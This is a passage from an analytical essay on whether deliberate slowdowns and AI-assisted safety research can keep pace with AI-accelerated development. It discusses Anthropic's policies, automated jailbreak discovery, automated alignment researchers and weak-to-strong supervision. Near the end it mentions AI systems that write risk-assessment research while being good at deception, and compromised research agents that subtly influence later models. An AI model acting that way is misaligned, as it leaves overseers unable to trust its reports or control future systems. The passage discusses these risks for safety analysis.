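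Anthropic may also keep people involved on purpose. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that the company doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, and that it is considering a policy change to preserve human control. Keeping people involved would recreate the bottleneck that AI's growing abilities are removing. The more of the work people kept, the lower the maximum pace of research would be.

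### Would a slowdown survive competition?

The most common objection is that a developer that slows down alone only falls behind. Anthropic argues in its own policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to study the best models. Semafor reports that one executive gave TIME a similar reason for dropping the old pledge to pause, saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

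Faster research makes this problem worse. Suppose a developer is ahead by what used to be three months of progress, and everyone's research then speeds up equally. Its rivals would need about six weeks to make that much progress at twice the old pace, 18 days at five times and nine days at ten times. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up the whole lead at twice the old pace, and at ten times the old pace it would be more than four times as long as the lead.

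Losing the lead may not be a disaster, however. Anthropic hopes its good practices will spread to other companies, which Amodei calls a race to the top. Thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that, by Amodei's account, a company can spread good practices from second place. Thezvi also objects that Anthropic speeds up the race towards superintelligence while it tries to raise standards, and that its standards are far too low. If influence doesn't require a lead, Anthropic could wait longer than 14 days without losing that influence.

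Another objection is that the developers set their own terms. Anthropic chose its waiting period and can shorten it. It also revised its scaling policy four times between February and July 2026. The policy allows any change that the board approves and the company publishes by the day it takes effect. Flexible rules have some value when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but a company is most likely to want a weaker rule when the existing one would hold it back the most.

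Amodei responds by asking for laws that require risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and measures to control the pace of development. Regulators could block the release of a model, or even its training and internal use. Such a law would deal with both objections inside one country, although foreign developers could continue. Amodei says American models are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in most cases, so at today's pace American companies could agree on a delay of a few weeks without losing their lead.

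The US government hasn't agreed to this. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both disagreed with the call to slow down, and the administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. For now, deliberate slowing in the United States depends mostly on what a few competing companies are willing to do. They have managed delays of weeks, which are useful when progress is twice as fast as before. At ten times the old pace, they would need to stop repeatedly, each time for long enough to finish their safety checks.

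### Can AI speed up safety research just as much?

Google DeepMind hopes that AI will speed up safety research along with the rest of AI research. Some safety work seems easy to speed up. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal covered only the filters that protect against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which it describes as typical of what AI is now uncovering across the industry.

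Anthropic's agents from the section on partial automation, which studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, worked on a harder problem. Anthropic calls them automated alignment researchers, alignment being the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The weaker model stood in for people who have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Anthropic scored each method with a simple fraction:

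share of the gap closed = (result − weak model's score) / (strong model's full score − weak model's score)

For example, if the weak model scores 60 per cent on a test and the strong one could score 80, closing 97 per cent of that gap, as the agents did, would bring the strong model to 79.4 per cent. Closing 23 per cent of it, as the human researchers did, would bring the model to 64.6 per cent.

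This is an impressive result on a problem that matters for safety, but Anthropic could calculate the score only because it already knew the right answers. Nobody could calculate the score's denominator for a model more capable than any person. Agents could still test many methods on weaker models, but people would then have to judge which ones to trust on the more capable model. That judgment could be a large part of the work, since the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

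The table shows how little of the work people could keep doing if safety research had to match a given speedup. The middle column uses Amdahl's law and assumes that AI does the rest instantly. The last column uses the 0.6 exponent from the section on training time to show how many times more staff a developer would need if it relied only on people.

| Speedup to match | Largest share of safety work that people can keep | Staff needed without AI |
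|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 3.2 times as many |
| 5 | 20% | 15 times as many |
| 10 | 10% | 46 times as many |

Moving 100 employees to safety work could therefore make a real difference at a speedup of 2, but at a speedup of 10, hiring and transfers would be hopeless and nearly all of that work would have to be automated.

That would create a problem that is much smaller in capabilities research. A flawed method for making models more capable usually lowers the next model's scores, so someone notices, but a flawed safety method may make an unsafe model look safe. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might produce much of the research behind a risk assessment while also being good at deception, and it recommends very high standards of evidence in that case. Outsiders could also take control of AI research agents. Sarma and colleagues point out that these agents already have access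 to laboratories' most sensitive code, data and models, and that a compromised agent could subtly influence later systems. Developers therefore have good reasons to keep more human checking in safety work than in the rest of AI research.

On the other hand, safety research may suffer less from a shortage of chips. Researchers can look for deception in a finished model, or test ways of monitoring it, without training a new one from scratch. In the formula from the section on experiment compute, a thousandfold increase in cognitive labour makes research only 3.8 times as fast if ρ is −0.5 and labour and chips have equal weight. If labour had a weight of 0.8 in safety research, the same increase would make it about 20 times as fast:

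(0.8 × 1,000^−0.5 + 0.2)^−2 ≈ 20

The weight of 0.8 is only an illustration, and some safety work, such as testing whether a new training method makes a large model more honest, needs as much compute as capabilities research. But developers control how they divide their chips. If safety had a tenth of the experiment compute, doubling its share would take only a ninth of the other researchers' compute.

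So safety work probably depends less on chips and more on human judgment. That helps with finding security holes or jailbreaks, where researchers can check results quickly. It helps less with deciding whether a highly capable model has goals of its own, because more agents would produce more evidence, but people would still have to judge whether to believe it.

Developers could also let safety researchers use each new model first. Anthropic's 14-day rule, as CNA describes it, covers only research on developing later models, so security and monitoring teams could apparently start using the new model immediately. Two weeks is a short head start, though. At ten times the old pace, the other researchers, still using the previous model, would do in that time what used to take them 20 weeks.
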